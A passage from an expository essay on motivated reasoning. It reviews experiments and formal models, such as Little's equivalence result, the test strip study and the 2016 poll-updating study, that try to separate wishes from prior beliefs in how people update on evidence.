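Prior beliefs could produce this pattern as well. Suppose everyone rates evidence only by how well it fits their own prior, regardless of their reasoning skill. Suppose also that among people with low test scores, Democrats give human-caused warming an average probability of 0.6 and Republicans 0.5. Among people with high scores, who may follow politics more closely and know better what their side believes, the averages are 0.9 and 0.3. If ratings rise in proportion to priors, the gap between the parties' ratings will be six times as large among high scorers. To a researcher who knew only each person's party and test score, skilled people would appear to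 be bending the evidence to suit their party.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore ran three studies with the usual design but also measured what participants already believed about the relevant facts. They then statistically estimated how party affected reasoning among people with similar beliefs. The effect of party did not disappear, but they found no evidence that it was stronger among more sophisticated thinkers. The effect of prior factual beliefs was fairly consistently stronger among those thinkers.

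This result takes away much of the support for the claim that skill makes people more politically biased. But it also means that prior beliefs about the issue, at least as the researchers measured them, do not explain the whole effect of party.

Kahan's work and these three studies share a weakness. They compared people who already differed in reasoning ability, and people who score well on reasoning tests differ from others in many other ways, including in what they know. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, dealt with this by varying how much people could think. They showed Americans six short arguments about climate change, three on each side, and asked how much they agreed with each. Half of the participants could take as long as they liked. The rest had to remember a pattern of dots while they read, and had 28 seconds to answer.

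People who had time to think gave answers more closely in line with their existing beliefs about the climate than people who did not. After the researchers allowed for those beliefs, the group with time to think agreed no more than the other group with arguments that suited their party. If people use deliberation to defend their party, that group should have agreed more. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that this result is consistent with unbiased reasoning but does not prove it, since people may also think hard to defend a belief they are fond of. The experiment also tested only whether deliberation makes party bias worse. A wish that takes effect before any deliberation would have affected both groups alike.

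Trust in sources may also play a part. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* reports that sophisticated thinkers in the United States held fewer false beliefs about COVID-19, but the difference was smaller among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats. When the researchers controlled for trust in liberal and conservative media, party no longer changed how sophistication related to false beliefs or to willingness to take precautions, but it still changed how sophistication related to how dangerous people thought the disease was.

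### What statistical control removes

Both the sophistication studies and the climate experiment rely on statistics to separate people's party from their beliefs, which is possible because the two don't match perfectly. Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree, while 8% of moderate Democrats said that it does not. It is less clear whether the party effect that remains after this separation comes from a wish.

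Some of it may be left over from beliefs that the researchers measured badly. Suppose that ratings depend only on people's priors, so that party has no effect of its own. Let ρ be the correlation between party and people's true priors, and λ the reliability of the survey's measure of those priors, where 1 means that it contains no random error. The share of the apparent party effect that survives after controlling for measured priors is then:

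(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

With ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, plausible values for a couple of survey questions, the share is 0.40, so the researchers would still attribute 40% of the original party effect to party when the true figure is zero.

Besides random error, measures of prior beliefs can miss some of the beliefs that matter. Bago and colleagues asked how serious a risk climate change is and how far people agreed that human activity causes it. One of the arguments in their study cites tree rings, ice cores and a study by scientists at Berkeley. Two people could answer both questions identically but disagree about whether tree rings are a good record of past temperatures, or whether to trust Berkeley. If such opinions correlate with party, their effect will look like an effect of party.

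Statistically controlling for prior beliefs can also remove some of the effect of motive. Kahan distinguishes confirmation bias, in which a person's existing beliefs determine how much weight she gives new evidence, from politically motivated reasoning, in which her attachment to a group determines it. Someone who has weighed evidence by group loyalty for years will have come to hold her group's beliefs. She will then give more weight to new evidence that fits those beliefs, even if they play no part in her reasoning, because her loyalty produced both the beliefs and the weighting.

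If researchers could measure loyalty perfectly, this would not mislead them, because they would correctly attribute the whole effect to loyalty. In practice they ask people which party they support, which is a crude measure. A person's opinion on climate change may be a better indicator of how committed she is than her party label. Some of the effect of loyalty would then appear as an effect of prior beliefs. The formula above also applies here, with party and prior exchanged, so the method tends to attribute more of the effect to whichever of the two the researchers measured better.

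Controlling statistically for prior beliefs also removes the real effect that past wishes had on those beliefs. Removing it is appropriate when testing whether a wish distorted how people read a particular study, because a reader is entitled to use her prior however she came by it, but not when measuring how much partisanship has distorted people's picture of the world. Controlling for measured priors is better than ignoring them, but the party effect that remains could overestimate or underestimate the effect of a wish.

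Better measurement would help, but Tappin and colleagues also point to experimental designs that can better isolate a political motive. Their argument implies that such a design should change what people want without changing what they know. The random choice of partner or opponent in Kunda's example of the history quiz did this. An experimenter can instead tell people exactly how reliable a message is, so that their opinion of its source matters less, or let them judge a study's method before they learn its result. Political wishes are harder to assign than quiz partners, which is one reason researchers have relied so heavily on the two designs Tappin and colleagues criticize.

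### Ratings of identical evidence as proof of bias

Ditto and colleagues assembled the largest body of results that the objection threatens. They first asked 951 visitors to a website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, and each side thought the other much more biased. To find out which side was right, they combined 51 American experiments in which more than 18,000 participants in total had evaluated closely matched material that either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between how well the material suited people's politics and how favorably they evaluated it was r = 0.245, with no real difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

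A correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. If one person evaluates material that suits their politics and another evaluates matched material that doesn't, the first will give the higher rating about 64% of the time. The tendency is clear, but many people don't follow it.

The combined result of the 51 experiments is good evidence that people on both sides judge the same material differently depending on which side it favors. It can't show how much of this comes from wishes. Combining experiments averages out errors that differ between them, but not a problem they all share, and all of them used outcome switching, party cues or something close to these. The similarity between liberals and conservatives doesn't help either, because equally strong priors would produce it as easily as equally strong wishes.

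Ditto and colleagues conceded that explanations in terms of prior beliefs are very hard to rule out, and chose their experiments to make such explanations less plausible. After two critics, Baron and Jost, argued that the results merely showed rational updating, Ditto, Clark and colleagues gave a more detailed defense in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. Under Bayes' rule, a prior should affect what a person believes after seeing the evidence, but the rule does not require the prior to affect how much weight the evidence deserves. They therefore left out experiments that had measured only people's general attitudes, and kept those in which people had judged the new material itself.

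The defense relies on a standard that Kahan also uses. He holds that someone who wants accurate beliefs should choose a likelihood ratio for new evidence by criteria that don't depend on her existing beliefs, let alone on her group. If her prior decided the ratio entirely, she would never change her mind, and if it decided the ratio in part, she would get to the truth more slowly. For example, the sceptic who counted his prior twice would need four studies instead of three to become 90% sure of the claim if he repeated his mistake each time.

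Kahan's standard seems right, but the ratings in these experiments don't show whether people met it. When an experimenter asks how good a study is, people may well say how likely they think it is to be sound. The believer and the sceptic rightly disagreed about that while agreeing on the likelihood ratio, so people can rate a study's quality differently even if they all gave the evidence the same, correct weight. To detect a violation of Kahan's standard, an experimenter would have to find out what likelihood ratio each person used.

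Judging a policy by its backers is even less like judging the strength of evidence. Ditto and colleagues counted endorsement of a specific policy as an evaluation of the material. But a voter who uses a party's support to work out what a vague bill would do is forming a belief about the bill from new information, as Bayes' rule allows.

This excuse is limited, because the prior strongly affects a judgement of soundness only when the reader is still unsure whether the study is sound after reading about its method. If she had been 99% sure the study was sound before seeing the result, instead of 80%, a result that agreed with her prior of 0.9 would leave her at 99% and one that disagreed would leave her at 97%, a gap of 2 points instead of 28. People who can see that a method is good should hardly let the result change their opinion of it. But most participants in these experiments were not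 experts on the topic and read a short description, so many had reason to be unsure.

Ditto and colleagues also reply that psychologists routinely treat different judgements of identical material as evidence of bias, for instance when people judge the same behavior differently depending on the race of the person who did it. Anyone who excuses partisans because they are using their priors would seem to have to excuse racial prejudice too. But a judgement can be unfair whatever its cause. An employer who marks down a job application because he believes a stereotype treats the applicant unjustly, whether or not he wants the stereotype to be true. The comparison is therefore a good reason to keep calling the partisan pattern a bias, in the sense of unequal treatment, but not to attribute it to a wish.

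Their other reply is that some experiments do better at separating motives from prior beliefs. In some, the experimenters made sure that people in different conditions had the same prior beliefs, and still found that people judged unwelcome information more harshly. In others, people's feelings about the information helped to explain why they dismissed it, which would be odd if they were only reasoning from their prior beliefs. The experiments with equal priors are stronger evidence because they address the objection directly. Feelings are harder to interpret, because a person can be annoyed by a claim simply because he is sure it is false.

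### Williams's case for a motive

Williams (2023), the philosopher to whom Tappin and Gadsby were replying, argues in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that partisanship does give people motives that bias their reasoning, but he agrees with the critics that the usual arguments for this fail. For example, Americans' views on abortion help predict what they believe about climate change and the effects of the minimum wage, although these questions have little to do with one another. Many people take this as a sign that partisans believe whatever their party needs them to. Williams replies that members of a party also read the same news and know the same people, so they may pick up the same beliefs without any wish to conform.

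He says much the same about people's choice of news. A conservative who watches only conservative channels may be avoiding unwelcome facts, but he may also think, with some reason, that people who share his values are less likely to deceive him.

Williams also does not treat departures from Bayes' rule as proof of a motive, since partisans may just be using rules of thumb. He adds that motivated bias among partisans is a matter of degree.

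Williams thinks the debate has stalled because those who believe in partisan motives have not explained clearly enough where the motives come from. He suggests that supporting a party gives people a motive to advocate for its interests, so they unknowingly act much like its press secretaries, starting from the position they have to defend and looking for the best available justification. He argues that this theory explains a wide range of findings better than theories that leave motives out.

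His argument then becomes that one explanation accounts for many findings at once, much as Kunda argued in 1990, rather than that a decisive experiment rules out prior beliefs. This argument has some force if explaining the findings by prior beliefs requires a new assumption for each one about what people believed or whom they trusted. It is weaker if the same few assumptions about priors and trust would cover most of the findings, as Tappin and colleagues and Druckman and McGrath suggest. Combining many experiments also doesn't resolve an ambiguity that they all share.

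Williams himself cites evidence that partisans can give up even strongly held political beliefs when they meet good counterarguments, and the theory has to explain this. It partly can, because a press secretary who wants to persuade anyone has to abandon claims she can no longer defend. To test the theory against the alternatives, researchers would need cases in which a party's interests change while the evidence and people's trust in its source stay the same.

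## Why belief change alone cannot reveal a motive

Some wishes change a person's beliefs exactly as a different prior would, so even perfect measurements of belief change could not reveal them. Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proved this in a working paper, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). Little returned to the problem in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025), an article in *Political Behavior*.

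### A wish that acts like a prior

Little assumes that people want their beliefs to fit the evidence but also like believing some things more than others, and that they compromise. Let qᵢ be the probability that the evidence supports for possibility i, pᵢ the probability that the person ends up giving it, and vᵢ how much she likes believing it. She chooses her beliefs to make this as large as possible:

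Σ pᵢvᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first sum is the pleasure she gets from her beliefs. The second, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far they have strayed from the evidence, and is zero when the two match. In a preliminary note, *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (2022), Little gives the solution:

pᵢ = qᵢe^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼe^(vⱼ)

She multiplies the probability of each possibility by e to the power of that possibility's appeal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a claim that is either true or false, this multiplies the odds by a constant.

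Suppose the coffee drinker's evidence supports a probability of 0.2 that coffee protects the heart, and her wish multiplies the odds by 4. If the appeal of "false" is zero, the appeal of "true" is then ln 4, or about 1.39. At a belief of 0.2, the quantity she is maximizing would be 0.28, all of it pleasure. At 0.8, she would enjoy the belief more but stray so far from the evidence that the total would again be 0.28. Her best compromise is 0.5, where the total is 0.47.

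She then reads an unfavorable study with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The evidence now supports odds of 1 to 12. Her wish turns these into 4 to 12, a probability of 0.25. Someone with no wish and an honest prior of 0.5 would also move to 0.25. The two continue to agree as more studies arrive:

| | What the evidence supports | Coffee drinker | No wish, prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
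| After a study with ratio 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After another with ratio 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After another with ratio 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

They agree because Bayes' rule multiplies odds by likelihood ratios and the wish multiplies them by 4, so applying the 4 last, as the coffee drinker does, gives the same answer as building it into the prior. Little calls the person without the wish the coffee drinker's "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" and shows that everyone whose motive works this way has one.

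Asking people about related beliefs as well as the main claim does not reveal a motive either. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little argues that a wish about one belief also distorts others connected with it, such as whether the scientific evidence supports a favored party. The sceptic in the earlier example, who had no wish about the claim H, gave it a prior of 0.1. After a study reported H, he gave a probability of 0.34 to H and 0.59 to the study's being sound. Suppose another person's evidence supported 0.5 for H before the study, but her wish for H to be false multiplies the odds against it by 9. She also ends up with 0.34 and 0.59, so her wish about H has made her doubt the study as much as the sceptic does, even though she has no wish about the study itself.

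### Neither a proof of motive nor a defense against one

If two groups react differently to the same news, this does not show that either has a motive. In the election model in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022), directional motives weaken the link between a politician's performance and voters' beliefs. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 that a senator is competent, and a loyal voter's wish raises this to 0.9. Bad news with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers an impartial voter's estimate by 25 points, from 0.5 to 0.25, but the loyal voter's by only 15, from 0.9 to 0.75. A voter with no loyalty and a prior of 0.9 would also drop by 15 points, so the loyal voter's smaller drop need not mean resistance to the news.

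The result also undermines any defense of partisans that relies on showing that a Bayesian could have reacted as they did. In Little's model, such a Bayesian always exists, even when the person is plainly motivated, so finding one is not evidence that the motive is absent.

Other evidence can still reveal the coffee drinker's wish. Someone who knew that her evidence supported only 0.2 would see that 0.5 was too high. An experimenter could also randomly assign people a wish, as in Kunda's history quiz, and compare their beliefs. Little accepts that some such experiments show an effect of motives, even when participants earn money for accuracy.

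### Wishes that leave a trace

The equivalence holds only if the wish multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the evidence turns out to be. In *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023) asked which distortions give the same result whether a person distorts her beliefs before or after receiving news. If the news can be a signal of any kind, and the distorted probabilities depend only on the undistorted ones, then generally only distortions that give each possibility a fixed weight do so. People with such a distortion behave as if they had received a private signal, so the coffee drinker's wish works like an extra study that only she has read.

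Little's way of measuring how far a belief strays from the evidence guarantees this kind of distortion, but it is not the only reasonable one. He gives several reasons for choosing it and admits that one is easier mathematics. A common alternative weights the logarithms by q instead of p. With that measure, a wish strong enough to take the coffee drinker from 0.2 to 0.5 would leave her at 0.35 after the first study, rather than 0.25, so she would have moved less than a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5.

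An observer could notice this only if he knew that the study's likelihood ratio was 1/3. Otherwise, he might conclude that she honestly gave the study a ratio of 0.54. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, stress that we can't judge whether someone followed Bayes' rule just from what they believed before and after. We also need to know how strong the evidence was, which is rarely clear for a news story or a political argument.

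A wish is easier to detect if it affects how people respond to every piece of news. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models a motivated reasoner as someone who acts as if the news came with an extra signal in favor of what she wants to believe. If the coffee drinker multiplied her odds by 4 again each time she read a study, an unfavorable study with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 would raise her confidence from 0.5 to 0.57, and a favorable one with a ratio of 3 would raise it to 0.92. A Bayesian cannot expect to become more confident whatever a study finds, because if one result is more probable when the claim is true, the opposite result must be less probable. If an experimenter showed opposite results to two similar groups and both became more confident, she would know that something was wrong even without knowing the likelihood ratio, but she would not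 know that a wish was responsible.

Whether a wish influences belief once or repeatedly may depend on what people compare their new belief with. In Little's model, people weigh how appealing a belief is against how far it is from what the evidence supports. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, instead measure the distance from the person's earlier belief, because their model penalizes changing one's mind in itself. If a wish had already influenced that earlier belief, it could influence belief again with each update.

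A wish can also have more influence after surprising news. *Inertial Updating* (2023) gives an example with three possibilities, whose prior probabilities are in the ratio 12 to 7 to 1, and a person who wants the least likely one to be true. When she learns that the second is false, Bayes' rule would give the first a probability of 0.92 and the third 0.08, but she gives the first 0.36 and the third 0.64. If she learns instead that the third is false, the possibility she wanted has been ruled out, so her beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly and do not reveal her motive.

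A wish may affect what people notice or remember rather than how they weigh it. The effect can then show up outside their beliefs, for example in which facts they recall. Little and Nunnari point out that final beliefs should not depend on the order in which people receive information, but a wish acquired early can change how they treat later information.

### Whether a prior that came from a wish is innocent

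Suppose the coffee drinker gives up coffee and no longer cares whether it protects the heart. If she remembers the evidence, she can return to 0.2. But if she remembers only her estimate of about 0.5, she will start from that when the next study appears and update by Bayes' rule. Her scrutiny of the study will then come from her prior, not from a current wish. But any doubt she has about an unfavorable result will still be wishful, because her old wish will have made it stronger than her information warrants.

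Everyone's beliefs may owe something to influences that have nothing to do with truth, such as where they went to school, but *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning* (Yim 2023) distinguishes between these influences. Some of them at least give people a framework for dealing with information, without which they could not judge evidence. Desires provide no such framework. This is a good reason to trust a prior that came from a wish less than one that came from an education, but it doesn't give us a way to tell them apart.

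*The Fake News Effect* (2020) shows that if two people reason towards opposite conclusions while receiving signals from the same distribution, their beliefs will tend to err in opposite directions. A researcher could therefore learn something about people's motives from their prior beliefs. But people seldom draw on the same evidence. If the coffee drinker read a trade association's leaflets while her neighbor read medical journals, they could err in opposite directions without either of them wanting a particular answer.

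We can show that a prior came from a wish only if we know what evidence the person had seen, what someone with nothing at stake would have concluded from it, and that the difference would not have arisen without the wish. Suppose a man thinks it 20% likely that coffee protects the heart, then unexpectedly inherits shares in a coffee company, and a month later thinks it 50% likely although he has read nothing new. A wish would be a good explanation. If he had spent that month reading the company's research, we could not attribute the change to a wish without knowing how good the research was and whether he chose it for its conclusions. Few experiments record such a history, and most people could not reconstruct one for their own beliefs.

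### What happens as evidence accumulates

A fixed wish affects belief less as people share more evidence. If the coffee drinker reads five independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the evidence will support a probability of about 0.001, and she will believe 0.004. Her odds will still be four times too high, but the gap in probability will have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 0.3. Slightly more than one additional study would offset her wish. Any prior short of complete certainty also matters less as evidence accumulates, whether or not it came from a wish, provided that people agree on how strong the evidence is.

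This may take a long time if the prior is extreme. Someone who starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of the claim needs nine such studies before he thinks it more likely false than true. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* uses strongly skewed priors to explain why many Americans still believed that the 2020 presidential election was rigged after courts had dismissed one lawsuit after another. It concludes that these people were better described as rational. Such priors could explain why they persisted, but by Little's argument that does not rule out a motive.

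Dismissing unwelcome evidence can stop people from learning altogether. Suppose that coffee does not protect the heart, and that out of 100 equally informative studies, about 75 correctly find no protection and 25 find some. A reader who accepts them all has 50 more studies on the correct side than on the wrong one. If she hopes that coffee protects the heart, and so accepts every study that finds protection but dismisses half of the others, the difference falls to about 12 and she learns a quarter as fast. If she dismisses two thirds of the others, she has 25 studies on each side and learns nothing. If she dismisses more than that, further research will make her more confident that coffee protects the heart. A reader who knew how much she was dismissing could correct for it, but Little and Nunnari cite evidence that people are unlikely to.

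A failure of people's beliefs to converge over years of shared evidence therefore suggests a cause other than a fixed wish or a stubborn prior, such as people filtering the evidence. But the filtering could still be honest. A reader who sincerely believes that industry pays for most studies of one kind may dismiss as many of them as a reader who dislikes their conclusions.

### Belief as an unconscious decision

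*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) offers a different mathematical model, in which a person unconsciously goes through two steps. She first uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. She then decides which hypothesis to accept, considering what she would gain or lose by accepting each one if it were true and if it were false. The hypothesis with the higher expected value becomes her conscious belief, and her confidence in it is the difference between the expected values. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain if God exists.

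In one example, accepting that the climate is changing is worth 10 to a person if it is true and 2 if it is false. If she unconsciously estimates the probability of climate change at 0.2, the expected value of accepting it is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the expected value of accepting the opposite is only 2, she will consciously believe in climate change even though she unconsciously considers it improbable.

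Rigoli rejects a model in which a wish raises a hypothesis's prior probability. Such a model predicts that people will generally overestimate the chances of what they hope for, but reviews of the experiments have found mixed evidence. In his own model, hoping that something is true has no effect by itself. If coffee protects the heart, a coffee drinker benefits whether or not she believes it, so the benefit adds equally to the value of accepting and of rejecting the claim. Only the consequences of believing it matter, such as being able to drink coffee without worrying.

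This is less damaging to Little's model than it seems. Little's vᵢ stands for how much a person likes believing something, and she could like believing it partly because her friends approve. The model predicts general optimism only if we also assume that people most like to believe whatever would be best for them if true.

Rigoli finds stronger evidence for lopsided losses. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are deadly. They gave a higher probability that he would pick a deadly apple when his father might put up a fence after hearing their estimate than when his father could do nothing. Rigoli suggests that effects like this may be the best evidence that motivation affects belief. But nobody wants the child to eat a deadly apple, so the experiment is not evidence of a directional motive. Participants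 may also have exaggerated their estimates to get the fence built, without believing them.

Rigoli's model also has the equivalence problem. Two of his characters, Jack and James, have both said that they believe in climate change. For Jack, accepting either hypothesis is worth 5 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so he accepts whichever is more probable. James dislikes changing his mind, so he gets a bonus for accepting climate change, whether or not it is true. With a bonus of 1.5, he accepts it whenever its probability is above 0.25. An observer who saw only which hypothesis James accepted could not distinguish him from someone who weighs the hypotheses as Jack does but started with prior odds three times James's. If the bonus is above 3, however, James will accept climate change whatever the evidence, as if his prior were 1. A strong enough motive in Rigoli's model can therefore withstand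 any amount of shared evidence, unlike a fixed wish in Little's. Rigoli argues that people will still rarely accept wildly unrealistic claims, because the value they can attach to any outcome is limited.

In Rigoli's model, news can also change what people want, and he uses this to explain backfire. Tom is mildly sceptical about climate change and hates Jane. When she says that climate change is the greatest threat to humanity, agreeing with her becomes so unpleasant that he grows more sceptical. Rigoli says that models without motives cannot explain this, but that is too strong, because the trade association's announcement that coffee was safe reasonably made one reader think it more dangerous.

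Still, his explanation makes predictions that could separate the two causes. Backfire should be stronger the more people dislike the source, however reliable they think it is. If distrust were the cause, backfire should instead be stronger the less reliable people think the source is, regardless of how much they dislike it. Testing this would require sources that people dislike but know to be reliable.

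## Experiments that set hope against expectation

Little's proof concerns what people believe, but a wish may be easier to detect in how thoroughly they check. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez measured this directly by letting people decide when a medical test was finished.

### Waiting for a strip of paper to turn green

Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to a newspaper column by the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News's *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. Everyone's strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, which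 was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

People who got bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was over, and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate, and came up with more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result. Waiting and retesting are better measures of scrutiny than the quality ratings in the death penalty experiment, because they record what people did.

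The same paper reports an experiment on judging other people. Participants turned over cards with unflattering information about a student's intelligence and could stop as soon as they had made up their minds. According to Gilbert's summary, quoted in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

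A wish to be healthy would explain both results, but so would an expectation of being healthy. Most people who feel well have good reason to think they are well. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 95% chance that she is healthy, and that a fifth of the strips that turn green take more than half a minute. If the strip hasn't changed after half a minute, the chance that it still will is 79% if green means healthy, but only 1% if green means deficient. Someone who wanted to know the answer but didn't care what it was would keep waiting in the first case and stop in the second.

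The accuracy ratings have the same problem. If the participant trusted the test as much as the readers in the earlier example trusted their study, a good result would leave her 87% sure that the test was sound, and a bad result would leave her 53% sure. In the card experiment, people may have thought that a pleasant student was probably bright, and so needed more cards to conclude otherwise. Stakes-driven scrutiny is a less likely explanation of the medical result, because with a dangerous condition, wrongly believing that you are healthy is usually the worse mistake, which is a reason to check a good result harder.

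In *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998), Ditto, Scepansky and colleagues varied how likely it was that a medical diagnosis had some other explanation. This changed how accurate people thought a bad diagnosis was, but not how accurate they thought a good one was, which suggests that people think more carefully about news they don't want.

However, people who expect to be healthy should respond this way even if they have no wish to be, because the test's accuracy should affect their belief in a bad result much more than their belief in a good one. Suppose again that a participant gives herself a 5% chance of having the deficiency, and that the test never misses a case. After a bad result, her estimate should rise to 84% if the test gives false alarms to 1% of healthy people, but only to 21% if it gives them to 20%. Now suppose that the test never gives false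 alarms but sometimes misses cases. After a good result, she should be more than 99.9% sure that she is healthy if the test misses 1% of cases, and still 99% sure if it misses 20%.

Ditto, Munro and colleagues then studied how motivation and expectation interact in *Spontaneous Skepticism* (2003). To separate the two, a medical experiment needs a good result and a bad result that surprise people equally. An experimenter might try to arrange this by telling everyone that half of people their age have the deficiency. A participant who applied this figure to herself would think a strip still blank after half a minute had a 17% chance of turning green, whether green meant healthy or deficient. But if she felt well and thought she was 70% likely to be healthy, the chance would be 32% if green meant healthy and 8% if it meant deficient. Expectation would then again give her a reason to wait longer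 for good news.

Even if the stated risks were equal, the experimenter would need to ask each participant how likely she thought she was to have the condition, and to ask before the test, since a bad result might change her answer. The medical experiments show convincingly that people check bad news more carefully than good news, and fear of illness very likely contributes. But healthy people generally hope for the result they expect, which makes them poor subjects for separating the effects of hope and expectation.

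### Voters who expected their candidate to lose

Before the American presidential election of 2016, many people wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. They would have welcomed a poll that showed Trump ahead, but it would have surprised them. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) studied such people to find out whether hopes or expectations had more influence on how people responded to polls.

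They recruited 900 Americans online and asked who they wanted to win. Participants then showed who they thought would win by moving a slider between the two candidates' names, placing it closer to a name the surer they were. The slider ran from 0 to 100, although participants could not see the numbers. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, admitted to dishonest or mistaken answers, or changed their beliefs by an extreme amount, which left 811:

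| | Expected Clinton to win | Expected Trump to win |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted Clinton to win | 279 | 91 |
| Wanted Trump to win | 314 | 127 |

The researchers deliberately recruited roughly equal numbers of people whose hopes matched their expectations and people whose hopes did not, so these numbers do not show how common each combination was among voters.

Each participant then read a short passage about national polls, with a bar chart. Participants were randomly assigned a version suggesting that either Clinton or Trump was likely to win. Both versions were believable because so many polls had been close. After some questions about polling, participants used the slider again. The researchers measured how many points each person had moved towards the candidate the polls favored, counting movement the other way as negative. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

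People shifted their beliefs further towards polls that favored the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. This effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis. Expectation had a larger effect, but it was the opposite of confirmation bias, since people shifted further towards polls that contradicted their expectations.

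Two things could explain why participants moved further towards polls that contradicted their expectations. A reader who is 80% sure that Clinton will win should move up 12 points, to 92%, after seeing polls with a likelihood ratio of 3 in Clinton's favor, but down 23 points, to 57%, after seeing equally strong polls in Trump's favor. Many participants had also started with the slider at or near one end, and could hardly move it any further that way. When Tappin and colleagues looked only at the 370 people who had started within 25 points of the middle, the effect of expectation nearly vanished, with median movements of 2.0 points towards polls that contradicted people's expectations and 1.8 towards polls that agreed with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of hope remained, with medians of 3.1 points towards welcome polls and 0.7 towards unwelcome ones.

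They also analyzed the 189 people who had started within 12.5 points of the middle, but this analysis deserves less weight. Because the group was small, they tested 2,000 artificial scores generated from its averages and spread. Artificial scores cannot contain more information than the 189 real ones, so the very small p-value for the effect of hope overstates the evidence.

Trump supporters at first seemed more swayed by their hopes than Clinton supporters were. Much of this difference arose because many Clinton supporters were already almost certain that she would win, so they could not respond to good news. Once the researchers excluded people who started out almost certain, the two groups looked similar.

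In Little's basic model, a wish acts like a prior, so two people with the same starting estimate should respond alike to the same polls, whatever they hope for. In the experiment, hope still made a difference after the analysis adjusted for people's starting confidence. If wishes caused that difference, they cannot have acted only as priors. A wish that influences people again each time they receive news could explain the difference.

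### What a measured hope leaves open

Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the polls that participants read, but could not assign which candidate they hoped would win. Nearly three quarters of the participants expected Clinton to win, so the experiment largely compares Trump supporters with Clinton supporters who shared that expectation and read the same polls. The two groups surely differed in more than their hopes. For example, a Trump supporter who thought the press favored Clinton would, whatever he hoped for, discount a report that she was ahead and take a report that Trump was ahead more seriously because it came from an unfriendly source.

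Loosely held expectations would explain only part of this result. People who expect their own candidate to lose might have picked up that expectation from commentators and be ready to drop it, which would explain why welcome surprises moved them a long way. But they should then also have responded more than other people to unwelcome polls, which agreed with their expectation, and they responded less. A rival explanation therefore has to make people respond more to welcome polls and less to unwelcome ones, as a difference in trust would.

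Mistakes in the first answer could do this too. Suppose a Clinton supporter thinks Clinton will probably win, but carelessly leaves the slider just on Trump's side of the middle. The researchers would classify her as expecting Trump to win. When she answers again, more carefully, she moves towards Clinton whatever she has read in the meantime. If the polls favored Clinton, she will seem to have accepted good news, and if they favored Trump, she will seem to have resisted bad news. Mistakes in the opposite direction would cancel out some of this effect, and the researchers excluded 48 people who admitted to dishonest or mistaken answers. But a slider without numbers is imprecise even for honest people, and misclassification is most likely near the middle, where the 370 people in the follow-up analysis had started.

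A group that used the slider twice without reading any polls would have shown how much answers drift through carelessness, but the experiment had no such group. Asking participants how much they trusted each kind of poll would have helped account for differences in trust. Randomly assigning people's hopes would deal with both problems, because trust and careless answers would then be about equally common on each side.

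Even so, this is stronger evidence of a wish than the strip experiment provides. It breaks the usual link between what people want and what they expect, and the remaining explanations depend on a particular pattern of either trust or mistakes.

The study measured how people changed their beliefs, but not how closely they scrutinized the evidence. Tappin and colleagues point out that people might still favor what confirms their beliefs when they search for evidence or judge its quality.

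### Good and bad news about one's own future

Other researchers have tried to show the influence of hope by comparing how much people change their beliefs after good and bad news about themselves. They have reported larger changes after good news about intelligence and looks, but the longest debate is about how people respond to news about their chances of suffering misfortunes. It began with *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), by Sharot, Korn and Dolan.

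*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes a task in which participants estimate how likely they are to experience each of 80 bad events, such as robbery or illness. After each estimate, they learn how common the event is among people like them, and later they estimate their own chances again. A figure of 30% is good news for someone who guessed 40% and bad news for someone who guessed 20%. On average, people revise their estimates more after good news. Sharot and her colleagues conclude that this is how people stay too optimistic.

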